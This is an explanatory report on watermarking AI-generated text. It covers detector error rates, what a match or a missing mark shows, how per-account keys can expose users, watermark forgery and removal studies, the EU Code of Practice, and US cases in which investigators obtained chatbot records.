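Brookings doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is good enough for spam detection or education. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer essays but miss more marked ones. If the scores of marked and unmarked essays follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that finds 95% of marked essays at a 1% false positive rate would find about 81% at 0.1%. At that lower rate, the university could expect about 40 correct flags and one wrong one. At one false alarm in a million, which Puccetti suggests a busy provider might want, the same detector would find only about 22% of marked essays.

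Some researchers claim much lower error rates on short texts. Li Chen and Kim calculate in an Effective Altruism Forum post that their method would flag an unmarked 100-word text less than 0.011% of the time. Such calculations usually assume that each word is independent evidence. If an essay repeats a phrase 20 times and the phrase happens to fit the key, a detector that counts every repetition will make the match look stronger than it is. A university would therefore want the error rate measured on real student essays as well as calculated.

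Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per essay, a student who writes 20 unmarked essays a year has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰), provided the errors are independent.

Even a very strong match can mislead someone who misreads its score. Suppose a detector reports that only one unmarked text in 100,000 would score as high as the restaurant comment. This doesn't mean there is a 99.999% chance that the comment is marked. If a news site tests a million unmarked comments and 100 marked ones, it should expect about ten unmarked comments to score that high, so about one in eleven of its matches would be wrong even if it found every marked comment.

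### What a missing mark means

A negative result can't show that a person wrote the text. The text may have come from another company's model, an open-weight model or a version of ChatGPT with no watermark. It may also be too short or too predictable, or someone may have changed it since. The United Nations University (UNU) quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude's mark may not survive in text that has been "heavily edited, paraphrased, translated, or mixed into other writing". OpenAI gives similar reasons why its image and audio checker may find nothing in AI-generated files, including that a file was made before the marks were introduced or a clip is too short.

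Suppose a teacher thinks a student is equally likely to have written a 400-token answer alone or copied it from a ChatGPT account that adds watermarks. If the teacher knew a copied answer would be unedited, a negative watermark test would lower the chance of copying from 50% to about 5%. If the teacher knew the student would have replaced a quarter of the words, the same result would lower the chance only to about 46%. But the teacher doesn't know how much the student would have edited the answer, or whether the student would have used a different model.

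Testing text for AI use is unfair to honest writers, because a false match can put them under suspicion but a negative result can't clear them. A student who used no AI has to rely on other evidence, such as drafts.

### From a match to a responsible person

An accuser may use a match to argue that a model was involved, that the model wrote most of the text, that a particular account requested it, or that a particular person is responsible. Which claim the accuser needs to prove depends on the accusation. A teacher whose student has signed an essay needs to know what the model contributed but may not need to identify the account. The restaurant owner wants to find whoever spread the lie and hardly cares how much of the comment a model wrote.

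The claim that a model was involved in writing a document can be wrong because of a chance error or because the document quotes AI-generated text. For example, a student might quote two paragraphs of a company's AI-written press release, with quotation marks and a footnote. The detector could correctly report a watermark even though the student never used a model. A test that locates the watermarked passages would help because it could show that the watermark is confined to the quotation.

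A detector's score doesn't measure how much of a text a model wrote. Suppose two essays are each 1,000 tokens long. In the first, a model freely composed 250 tokens with an average entropy of one bit each, and the student wrote the rest. In the second, a model translated the student's whole essay, with an average entropy of a quarter of a bit per token. Both essays contain 250 bits of entropy from the model, so Sander and colleagues' formula gives them the same minimum gain in score. But the model generated a quarter of the tokens in the first essay and all of them in the second, although the ideas in the second were all the student's.

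Proofreading causes the same confusion on a smaller scale. According to 樊, text gets OpenAI's watermark even if someone uses the model only to polish a sentence or two, although a detector may not find so faint a mark. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, points out that a positive result wouldn't show how much a person edited the text, and that a watermark doesn't determine who owns the text.

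In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp and three co-authors (2026) argue that the presence of AI-influenced text may correlate poorly with how much a researcher contributed intellectually, even if a journal could detect such text perfectly. A scientist could spend years on an experiment and let Claude write up the results, while another could type out somebody else's argument by hand, and only the first paper would test positive. A journal that cares about original work would still need to examine the research, though one that only wants authors to disclose their use of AI could learn something from a watermark.

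Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks can't show that a particular account requested a text. To show that, an accuser would need the provider's records or a mark containing an account identifier. Searching many accounts also produces false matches. If the account belongs to a reseller, the accuser would need the reseller's records too. Even the right account may belong to someone uninvolved in the dispute. For example, that person might have published a harmless AI-generated paragraph on a blog, and the accuser might have copied most of it into a complaint about a restaurant.

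**A particular person is responsible.** A family or office may share an account, and a thief may use somebody else's password. If the evidence is 90% likely to point to the right account, and the account holder is 90% likely to be the person who used it, the chance that both are true is 81%. The owner would still have to establish who posted the comment and whether that person knew it was false. The news site's login records and the prompt stored by the provider would help more with this than another watermark test.

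### Protecting innocent sources

People can also imitate a watermark to make a source appear responsible for text it didn't produce. A low false positive rate doesn't protect against this, because it measures only accidental matches.

A digital signature, like the one in a file's content credential, would be the most direct defence. But for plain text, Milis and colleagues found no signature method that is robust, fast and publicly checkable all at once. Some methods work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, and others don't work where the model has little choice of words.

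Meta's two-key watermark allows a statistical check instead. A genuine text should score about equally well under the public and secret keys, so a large gap between the scores suggests tampering. The provider can test for such a gap with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In Milis and colleagues' tests, this check caught most but not all of the strongest forgeries, so finding no gap doesn't prove that the mark is genuine.

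Investigators can also check a watermark against the provider's records. If a comment carries a company's watermark but the company has no record of generating anything like it, the watermark is suspect. But the company's records have gaps, so this check isn't conclusive either.

### What a fair process would require

樊 recommends using a match only as a reason for a person to review the text, with particular caution for short texts and mathematics. In a fair review, a university would tell students which uses of AI it allows and choose which essays to test before testing any. A teacher who tests a student's old essays one after another until one comes back positive should also count all the negative results.

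The accused person should receive the exact text that the university tested, the detector's score, the threshold and the false positive rate. That rate should be measured on similar writing, including work by people who used permitted help with grammar or translation. An independent person should be able to repeat the test, which is difficult while providers control who can use their detectors. A public key like Meta's would at least let an accused student run a weaker version of the test.

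The review also needs evidence that doesn't share the detector's weaknesses. Rerunning the detector on the same text will usually repeat the same error. A commercial style detector is a separate test, but it might react to the same AI-polished sentences, in which case its agreement would be weak evidence of who wrote the essay. Drafts, the document's edit history or a conversation about the essay's argument would give the teacher better evidence. In the restaurant case, a court could compare the news site's records with the provider's stored conversation and hear the account holder's explanation.

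The accuser should have to prove the case. Many honest writers keep no drafts, and some explain their work badly when nervous, so neither should count as an admission of guilt. Whoever decides the case should be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient, and the accused should be able to appeal to someone else.

How much certainty the university needs depends on what it plans to do. Odds of 5 to 1 are enough for a teacher to ask a student how they wrote an essay. But if the university expelled everyone its detector flagged at those odds, about one in six of the expelled students would have handed in an essay with no watermark.

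## Can marking text expose the people who use it?

Even a correct match can harm the person behind a text. Suppose a nurse uses a chatbot to write a signed cooking newsletter and anonymous posts about unsafe staffing at a hospital. Anyone who could show that both came from one account would know who wrote the posts. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) argues that a watermark can link the newsletter to the posts even when it carries no message, as long as each account has its own key.

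These papers show that marked text can be traced to the user, but they report no case of anyone doing this. Anthropic and OpenAI say their marks contain no information about the user, so the argument is about what a provider could set up or a government could require.

### With and without the detector

An *internal observer* is anyone who can run the detector and knows which key belongs to which account. A social media platform or a police force would count if the provider gave it both kinds of access. To attribute a text, the observer tests it with every key and picks the key with the highest score. If that score passes the key's threshold, the observer names the account linked to that key, and otherwise names nobody.

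An *external observer* has no keys, no detector and no list of accounts. They collect texts from known sources, such as posts under a named profile or a company's byline, and train a classifier to recognise the same sources in anonymous texts. This works only if a source's known and anonymous texts were marked with the same key. Even then, it may identify only a profile, not the legal name of the person who runs it.

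An outsider can learn to recognise a key without seeing it because the key slightly biases an account's word choices. In the green list watermark that Aremu and colleagues used for this test, the key and the single preceding token determine which half of the vocabulary is green. Each account's texts therefore favour a different set of words after "the". A single text shows very little of this bias, but a classifier can learn it from thousands of texts.

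### The experiments

Aremu and colleagues tested twelve zero-bit watermarks, nine for text and three for images, with up to 16 simulated accounts. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B generated the texts. All the accounts used the same prompts, so a text's subject could not reveal which account it came from, and the test prompts did not appear in the training data. The internal tests covered all twelve watermarks, but the external tests covered only the green list and one image watermark, Tree-Ring.

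| Test with 16 accounts | Correct account, text | Correct account, images |
|---|---|---|
| With the detector and the list of keys | at least 96% | at least 96% |
| Without them, after training on 4,000 known examples per account | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| Without them, when all accounts share a key | near chance | near chance |
| Without them, when there is no watermark | near chance | near chance |
| Guessing | 6.25% | 6.25% |

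The outsider's classifier was right 11.3% of the time with only 100 known texts per account, not much better than guessing. With 4,000, its top three choices included the right account 90% of the time. The results for shared keys and unmarked text show that the separate keys made the accounts identifiable. Real users would also differ in what they write about, so a shared key would not make them anonymous, but it would stop the watermark from helping to tell them apart.

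An outsider may care about only one person. Aremu and colleagues trained another classifier to separate one account from the other 15. It recognised all 100 of the target's texts but wrongly assigned 48 of the other 1,500 texts to the target, a false positive rate of 3.2%. In a forum with 10,000 posts, ten of them by the nurse, the same error rates would produce ten correct matches and about 320 wrong ones. A match would be poor evidence against the nurse, but an employer looking for a whistleblower might still use the matches to draw up a list of suspects.

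### How far the results reach

The 96% figure may be too high for commercial watermarks, because an internal observer can't attribute a text if the detector misses its mark. One of the nine text methods was SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on prose from two smaller open-weight models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in only 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. The models, text lengths and watermark settings may explain the difference.

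The risk of a false match also grows with the number of accounts. Aremu and colleagues set each key's threshold so that 1% of texts written under other keys would pass that key's test. If the errors were independent, a text from a seventeenth account would have a 15% chance of passing the test for at least one of the 16 keys (1 − 0.99¹⁶). A provider with millions of accounts would therefore need much stricter thresholds.

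The outsider's task is even harder. Someone who published one generated text a day would take 11 years to produce 4,000, although a shop with a large online catalogue might already have that many product descriptions. Claude's watermark also depends on several preceding words instead of one. Any particular combination of words comes up less often than a single word, so an outsider should have fewer repetitions to learn from. Aremu and colleagues did not test longer contexts. They expect unbiased watermarks to expose less to outsiders, but did not test that either.

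They also left the texts unedited, so nobody knows whether an outsider could still recognise an account after paraphrasing. But their classifier judged each text alone. An outsider with 20 posts under one pseudonym could combine the evidence and might need a weaker signal in each. So far, identification by outsiders has been shown to be possible only for one kind of text watermark, with a small group and a lot of training data. The risk from someone who has the detector and the list of keys is much better established.

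### What a mark adds to the provider's logs

Aremu and colleagues argue that separate keys add a privacy risk even if they tell the provider nothing new. Many providers store their users' conversations and can already find out which account received a text. But those logs stay with the provider, whereas the mark travels with the text, and anyone who has the detector and the key list can use it to identify the account.

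For a provider with complete logs, the objection is largely right. Logs also contain prompts and private drafts, which a watermark can't reveal, and a log search may find a reworded passage that has lost its watermark. Separate keys matter more when the logs have gaps, because the keys could still lead to the nurse's account.

They would also make it easier for a provider to give someone else the ability to trace text. An investigator who relies on logs has to return to the provider for each new text, and the provider may insist on another court order. A police force with its own copy of the detector and the key list could test every post on a forum without asking again. Aremu and colleagues accept that tracing a text for an authorised investigation is a proper use of a watermark, but they object to access that continues after the investigation ends, because the police could then attribute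 everything the same account published later.

These objections are weak against a provider that uses one key for everyone, because the police would still need the provider's logs or other evidence to find the nurse.

### Who shares a key, and for how long

Sharing one key among a group of accounts lowers the risk of exposing a user but doesn't remove it. If a provider divided 100 million accounts evenly among 1,000 keys, a match would narrow the source to about 100,000 accounts. The choice of group also matters. If each business customer had its own key, a match on an anonymous post could show that the post came from a particular hospital's subscription.

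Changing keys regularly makes it harder to connect texts over time. If the nurse's key changed every month, an outsider could not use a newsletter from March to recognise a post from May. The outsider would also have to collect enough known texts from a single month. An internal observer with a list of old and new keys could still connect texts from different months.

Deleting the names from that list would help only partly, because the old keys would still link the nurse's posts to one another. A provider couldn't simply throw away the old keys either, because under the EU Code, companies that replace a detector must make sure the new one recognises content they marked earlier. Aremu and colleagues recommend considering group keys, key changes and limits on access, but have not tested how well any of them works.

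Nemecek and colleagues argue that no external test can tell whether accounts share a key. The classifier experiment suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for some watermarks. An auditor could open 16 ordinary accounts, send them the same prompts and train a classifier on several thousand answers from each. If it identified the accounts much more often than the 6.25% expected by chance, separate keys would be a likely explanation, though the auditor would have to rule out other causes, such as personalised settings. A result near chance would be less informative, since the classifier might have missed a subtle pattern. To confirm that everyone shares a key, an auditor would still need to inspect the provider's systems.

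### What the EU Code protects

The European Commission's Code of Practice covers access to detectors in sub-measure 2.1.2 and privacy in 2.1.3. Under the Code, companies should generally let the public check content that the public may see. It allows limits on detectors for ordinary text only until more reliable detectors become standard.

Users of the detector can also ask for a digitally signed record of a result. The record must include a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector, and the time of the test. An accused student could use the record to check that a university had tested the right version of an essay.

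The privacy rules mainly concern what happens to a text after someone submits it for checking:

| Matter | What a company that signs the Code must do |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Treat the text as privacy-sensitive and protect it during transfer and storage |
| Purpose | Use the text for detection, with limited exceptions such as preventing abuse |
| Storage | Delete the text immediately after the test and keep no word-for-word copy |
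| User data | Collect no more than the service needs, apart from similar limited exceptions |
| Security | Protect access to the detector if uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark |

Companies may keep minimal traffic logs for security. The Code also encourages them, where feasible, to let people submit a derivative of the text that does not reveal its meaning. These rules reduce the danger EFF identified for private messages.

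The two sub-measures do much less for the person who generated the text. They do not limit how many keys a provider may use, how long it may keep a list of key holders, or how often an authority may test one person's writing. The Code also requires companies to give law enforcement and other approved groups free access to the detector, with no limit on the number of requests. That access reveals little about users if everyone shares a key and the detector answers only yes or no. With separate keys and a list of account holders, police could use the detector to track someone's public writing.

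The Code's rule on reporting results could also expose users. It requires companies to include in the result any additional information a watermark contains. Read on its own, the rule could cover an account number, though EU data protection law would restrict a company's ability to disclose it.

WITNESS (2026) objected to the second draft of the Code because the main rule on metadata did not address privacy, and argued that the GDPR did not provide enough protection. The final rule encourages companies to add more detail to metadata but leave out privacy-sensitive information. If that information is strictly necessary, or a user asks to include it, the company must follow EU data protection law. The rule on watermarks has no similar passage. Aremu and colleagues want explicit limits on who may approve repeated attribution, for what purpose and under whose oversight. They also want the people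 affected to have a way to challenge it.

### Giving the public a detector

Restricting a detector protects users from strangers but leaves them dependent on the people who control it. *DHMark* (2026) points out that a detector with a secret key centralises checking. Publishing the key lets anyone check text, but if it also lets people create marked text, a match no longer proves that the provider's model wrote the text. The paper distinguishes public detection from *public verifiability*, in which anyone can check a mark but only an authorised issuer can make a valid one.

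Milis and colleagues measured how much an attacker would gain from a detector at different levels of detail. These are their results for Aaronson's watermark with two keys, when the public detector used both:

| What the detector reveals | Mark removed by rephrasing | Mark removed by changing 10% of the text | Mark forged by changing 10% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is private | 82.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
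| Only yes or no | 92.9% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

A yes-or-no answer helped attackers only a little, mostly because they could tell when to stop. With scores for individual tokens, they could see exactly which words to replace. Even one score for the whole text is risky, because an attacker can remove a word and see how much the score changes. Nemecek and colleagues ask for detectors that report scores. Independent researchers need these scores to check a company's claims, but an attacker could use them to remove or forge a mark. Giving scores only to approved researchers would be a reasonable compromise.

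Publishing only one of the two keys, as Meta's TextSeal allows, limits what an attacker can see. The watermark chooses between the keys at random for each token, so the published key detects about half of the signal. To check for tampering, Milis and colleagues add up the differences between each token's public and private scores. They then repeat the sum many times, randomly flipping the signs of the differences each time. If none of 999 random totals is as large as the real one, the probability of such a large gap by chance is (1 + 0) / (1 + 999), or 0.001.

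A public key could improve privacy by letting recipients test private messages on their own computers instead of sending them to the provider. Outsiders could also open several accounts and check that the public key detects the mark in text from all of them, which would be good evidence that the accounts share the public half of the watermark. But the provider could still give each account a different private key, so the test would not rule out hidden account tracing.

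Another way to protect individuals is to publish only totals. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, compare this to testing wastewater for a disease, which shows how widespread an infection is without testing each resident. A university could estimate how much student work contains a watermark and then change its assignments instead of accusing students. If D is the detection rate, F the false positive rate and Q the share of essays that the detector flags, the share with a watermark is:

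P = (Q − F) / (D − F)

Suppose the detector finds 59% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If it flags 6.8% of all essays, the estimated share of marked essays, P, is (6.8% − 1%) / (59% − 1%), or 10%. The detector would miss many marked essays, but the estimate could still be useful if the error rates fit the university's essays. The university would also have to discard the individual results, or a later administrator could use them against students.

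Susser and colleagues warn that the value of personalised watermarks for surveillance could give providers a commercial reason to adopt them. They consider such marks much less realistic for text than for images or video, because text has less entropy. Low entropy does limit marking in short answers and light corrections, but it gives less protection to a blog post, since other researchers have recovered 32-bit numbers from most 200-token texts in laboratory tests.

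### What a writer's own style reveals

Removing every watermark would not make the nurse anonymous. Tests by Desai and colleagues showed that some people also have recognisable writing habits. Whether someone remains recognisable after using a model depends on how much the model changes their text.

*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) measured this on blog posts, emails from the energy company Enron and Reuters news articles. Before any AI editing, a method based on surface features of the writing scored between 0.81 and 0.94 at identifying the author. Another method, LUAR, which uses a neural network to compare writing styles, scored between 0.71 and 0.82. Heavy rewriting by a model then reduced the scores of the surface method:

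| Texts | Score before rewriting | Fall after heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 81.0% | 38.5 points |
| Enron emails | 93.8% | 28.7 points |
| Reuters articles | 91.0% | 10.0 points |

Correcting only the grammar had a much smaller effect. The Reuters writers may have remained easier to identify because each reporter tends to cover the same subjects, and a rewrite usually keeps the names and facts. Combining several original messages also made identification more reliable. These tests show that asking a model to fix the grammar offers little protection from an employer who has a list of staff and samples of their writing. They don't show that someone could find the nurse among everyone on the internet, because they only involved choosing from a known set of authors.

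In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found that human text edited by a model keeps much of its human character. They compared texts from eight models in five subject areas. Measures of entropy and vocabulary consistently separated generated text from human writing. Entropy and vocabulary variety both increased in fully generated text, but when a model edited a person's text, entropy fell and vocabulary became only slightly more varied. Style measures could distinguish edited text from generated text but were much worse at distinguishing it from human writing. Shan and colleagues did not try to identify individual authors, but their results fit the finding that grammar corrections leave most of an author's style intact.

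A user may therefore replace one kind of trace with another. A lightly edited text keeps its author's habits and may contain too little of the model's wording for a detectable watermark. Heavy rewriting hides more of those habits but makes the watermark easier to detect, because more of the wording is the model's. If all users share a watermark key, heavy rewriting can help the nurse, whose posts will look more like those of other users. If each account has its own key, the rewriting could hide the nurse's style but add a more reliable identifier.

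### Chat records without names

Providers can remove names and account numbers from stored chats, but the people who wrote them may still be identifiable. Users usually write prompts in their own words, so someone with other samples of a person's writing could compare the two. Prompts are often short, which makes this harder, but a long conversation may contain as much of the user's prose as several emails. The results for blogs and emails suggest that the risk is real, though they don't measure how often identifying people this way would work on chat records.

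The facts in a conversation can be more revealing than its style. Suppose a user in a city of a million people mentions owning a restaurant, speaking Greek at home and having twins. To take invented rates, if one resident in 1,000 owns a restaurant, one in 50 speaks Greek at home and one in 50 has twins, and these facts are independent, the expected number of people who fit all three is:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.4

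The user is therefore probably the only resident who fits all three facts. Because none of them is a name or an address, software that removes only obvious identifiers might leave them all in place.

In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches, with each user's name replaced by a single number. This let reporters at The New York Times read each user's searches together, and they identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from what she had searched for. Chat records that keep a user's conversations together carry the same risk. Separating the conversations would help, unless someone could reconnect them by their style or by details they share.

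The Code partly addresses this. Companies that choose to log text so they can recognise it later must log only the model's output, and must let users control what the logs contain and how long they last. The Code also states that this option creates no general commitment to keep prompts. Leaving out prompts removes most of the user's own writing, but the output may still include facts the user supplied. If the restaurant owner asks for a letter to the twins' school, the letter may contain the names of the children and their school, and the owner's signature.

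## How have users of AI been identified in practice?

In September 2025, federal investigators obtained a warrant for the ChatGPT records of someone they knew only by an online username. They didn't have an account name, but they had prompts and replies that the suspect had shared with an undercover agent. Lawyers call this a *reverse warrant* because investigators start with a piece of content and ask a company which user it belongs to. The warrant, in *United States v. Hoehner*, became public in Maine in October 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) describes it as the first known federal warrant seeking user data from OpenAI.

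### A Star Trek question and a poem

Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been looking since 2019 for a person who helped run child abuse sites on the dark web, which people visit through anonymising software. There were at least 15 sites with at least 300,000 users, according to heise's *Precedent*. While chatting with an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the ChatGPT exchanges with the agent.

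The suspect's exchanges with ChatGPT had nothing to do with the alleged crimes. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes another exchange about a 200,000-word poem. The suspect pasted in ChatGPT's sample, a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

Prosecutors used this material to specify the account they wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant quoted the Sherlock Holmes prompt, dated it to about April 18, 2025, and included ChatGPT's responses. The warrant required OpenAI to hand over the account holder's names, login details, session records, IP addresses and other identifying details for that month. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet. Riana Pfefferkorn,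 in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, notes that the public doesn't know what was in it.

Several people might have typed the one-line question about Sherlock Holmes, but a model rarely gives the same long reply twice. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely, because the account's user must have entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. The investigators also knew which company to ask and roughly when the exchange took place. The restaurant owner has a paragraph of text but doesn't know the prompt, the date or the provider.

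### What gave the suspect away

Published accounts disagree about whether OpenAI's data revealed the suspect. The headline of heise's article says the agency identified the suspect with ChatGPT data, but the article says investigators did not need the data in the end. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) says the request helped solve the case. Gizmodo, relying on a Forbes report, says the government did not ask OpenAI for identifying information because it believed it already knew who the suspect was.

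Gizmodo's description of the request must be wrong, since the warrant demanded names and IP addresses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the supporting affidavit also stated that investigators had been unable to identify the suspect beyond a username.

The criminal complaint shows most clearly how investigators identified the suspect. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the suspect told the undercover agent in July and August 2025 about being too overweight for a job with the military. Military recruiters told investigators that an applicant had been over the weight limit at a first interview in about June or July. The suspect later reported progress, and the recruiters confirmed that the applicant now met the guidelines. heise lists other remarks the suspect made in the forum chats, including mentions of seven years spent in Germany and a father who had served in Afghanistan.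 Investigators connected these details to a 36-year-old who had worked at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany, and prosecutors brought charges.

The public evidence therefore suggests that the suspect's own remarks, checked with the recruiters, led to the identification. None of the remarks contained a name, but very few people would have matched all of them. OpenAI's spreadsheet may have confirmed the result, which would make Abdalla's account partly right, but none of these sources shows what it added. The affidavit and the press reports could both be accurate about the suspect's identity if investigators found the name after applying for the warrant.

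### Does US privacy law cover a chatbot?

The Maine investigators relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when companies may disclose their customers' communications. The government generally needs a warrant for the content of messages, but a subpoena can be enough for some other records, such as basic account details. The Act covers *electronic communication services*, such as email and phone companies, and *remote computing services*, such as cloud storage. Congress wrote these categories long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot user does not send a message to another person.

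Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* argues that the Act applies anyway. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange of information between a browser and a website's computer as an electronic communication. They have also treated search queries and information entered in online forms as content. A prompt is similar, and the model's reply is content too, because it conveys the substance of the exchange. If Pfefferkorn is right, investigators need a warrant for both prompts and replies.

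Pfefferkorn finds some support in paragraph 4 of the Maine affidavit, which cites the Act's rules on stored content and customer records. This looks like an admission by the federal government that the Act covers OpenAI, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the paragraph from a template for email warrants. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a panel of specialists also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

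The US Constitution may protect chats separately. The Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches, but under the *third-party doctrine*, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 but declined to apply it to 127 days of phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

The court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. After a robbery at a credit union, police had used a *geofence warrant*, a warrant for a company's data on whose phones were near a place at a certain time. Google narrowed the results in several steps and gave the police three names. The court held, six to three, that accessing even about two hours of one user's location history was a search (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). It rejected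 the argument that users had given up their privacy by letting Google collect the data.

*Chatrie* concerned location records, so it doesn't settle whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat records. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, combine it with *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision that required a warrant for the content of stored emails. They argue that prompts are also content, and often reveal more than search queries because people explain their motives and plans to a chatbot in full sentences. The comparison is persuasive, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

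### Searching many accounts to find one

A warrant must also describe what investigators may search for and take. This requirement, called *particularity*, is meant to stop the police from rummaging through people's belongings in the hope of finding something. Pfefferkorn thinks the Maine warrant was properly limited because it concerned one user and the affidavit gave good reasons to suspect that user of a crime.

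Pfefferkorn contrasts the OpenAI warrant with one for everyone who searched online for the address of a burned building. The results might include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. A chatbot warrant could also cover uninvolved people. If the agent had known only that the suspect once asked ChatGPT for a pancake recipe, OpenAI could have found a very large number of matching accounts.

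Even a precise request may require the provider to search the chats of people who are not suspects. The Maine warrant didn't name an account, so OpenAI presumably had to search many users' records. Courts could treat that search as harmless if a computer does it and discloses only the matching account, or they could decide that a warrant for one person can't justify searching everyone else's private conversations, however specific the prompt. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a geofence warrant as a *general warrant*, meaning one that leaves officials too much freedom to search. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court left the question of particularity to the lower courts.

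Lawyers disagree on how to classify the Maine warrant. The Congressional Research Service calls it a reverse warrant, while Suarez and Mieczkowski call it targeted because the government was after one suspect. Both descriptions fit, because the investigation was about one person but OpenAI had to find the suspect's account from the content of the chats.

OpenAI's own rules could block broader requests, because they require government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue" and state the period they cover (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses chats to US law enforcement, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. US authorities can also ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek an order, and can renew that request for another 90 days.

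The policy doesn't specify whether OpenAI can identify an account from a prompt. OpenAI's response in the Maine case suggests that it can, at least when the prompt comes with two long replies. Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account this way could probably produce a list of everyone who entered a certain prompt. Such a list would seem to break OpenAI's rule, but the rule is a company policy that OpenAI could change.

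Such requests can grow quickly. After Google began to comply with geofence warrants, they came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google later changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it is developing encryption that would make users' messages inaccessible even to OpenAI. This would similarly prevent it from searching those messages for a prompt or a published text.

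The restaurant owner can't use the government process, but OpenAI has a separate one for civil cases. In those cases, it discloses only the information the law allows and, where possible, notifies the user first (OpenAI, 2026).

### Cases that began with a known suspect

In most of the other cases, investigators already knew whom they suspected and used the chats as evidence of what that person had done or thought:

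| Case | How the person came to investigators' attention | How they obtained or sought the AI records |
|---|---|---|
| *Hoehner* | Remarks to an undercover agent, checked with recruiters | Warrant to OpenAI that quoted prompts and replies |
| Simon Tuck | Already a suspect in a harassment investigation | Warrant for prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot |
| *Heppner* | Already the target of a fraud investigation | Search of the defendant's home |
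| *Kim* | Already a defendant in a securities fraud case | Warrant to OpenAI |
| A vandalism case | Already a suspect | Search of the suspect's phone, with consent |

The FBI accuses Tuck of using Grok to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman without her consent, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. The prompts the FBI obtained may show how the videos were made, but it did not need them to find Tuck because, as Pfefferkorn notes, it could tell the company whose account it wanted.

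Benjamin Heppner used Claude to prepare defence strategies after learning of the investigation. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Rules Client’s AI-Generated Materials Are Not Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* reports that FBI agents at Heppner's home found 31 documents recording these exchanges. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents. In *Kim*, the defendant tried to stop a warrant for ChatGPT records on similar grounds. In June 2026, a judge refused to stop the warrant but left the defendant free to object later to the use of particular chats.

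The suspect in the vandalism case gave police the passcode to a phone that contained ChatGPT conversations about the consequences of smashing windshields. Police can read chats on an unlocked phone or a printout without help from the provider, so neither encryption on the provider's servers nor a strict disclosure policy would have protected Heppner or this suspect.

### What the request figures show

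Governments are asking AI companies for user data much more often than they did two years ago. These are the numbers of requests that OpenAI has reported:

| Period | Account and other non-content data | Chats and other content | Emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

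The total rose about elevenfold in a year and a half but is still tiny for a service that had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Anthropic received 22 requests covering 63 accounts in the second half of 2025, and provided data in response to nine of those requests.

These figures don't separate requests that named an account from requests that quoted a prompt, so nobody can use them to count reverse warrants. But in the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests, so no single request in that period can have given a government the chats of hundreds of users. The figures don't include accounts that OpenAI searched but whose data it didn't hand over.

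OpenAI's notification policy has a similar gap. OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their information, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Someone whose chats OpenAI searched without finding a match would probably never learn of the search.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

A much larger demand for chats came from a lawsuit that wasn't about any user. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to examine real ChatGPT conversations for answers that infringed their copyright.

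In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve records that might be relevant, Simon Willison reported in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The order covered temporary chats, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days. The court later scaled back the order, but the records OpenAI had already saved remained available as evidence. Suarez and Mieczkowski warn lawyers that deleting a conversation clears it from the client's screen but not from the server.

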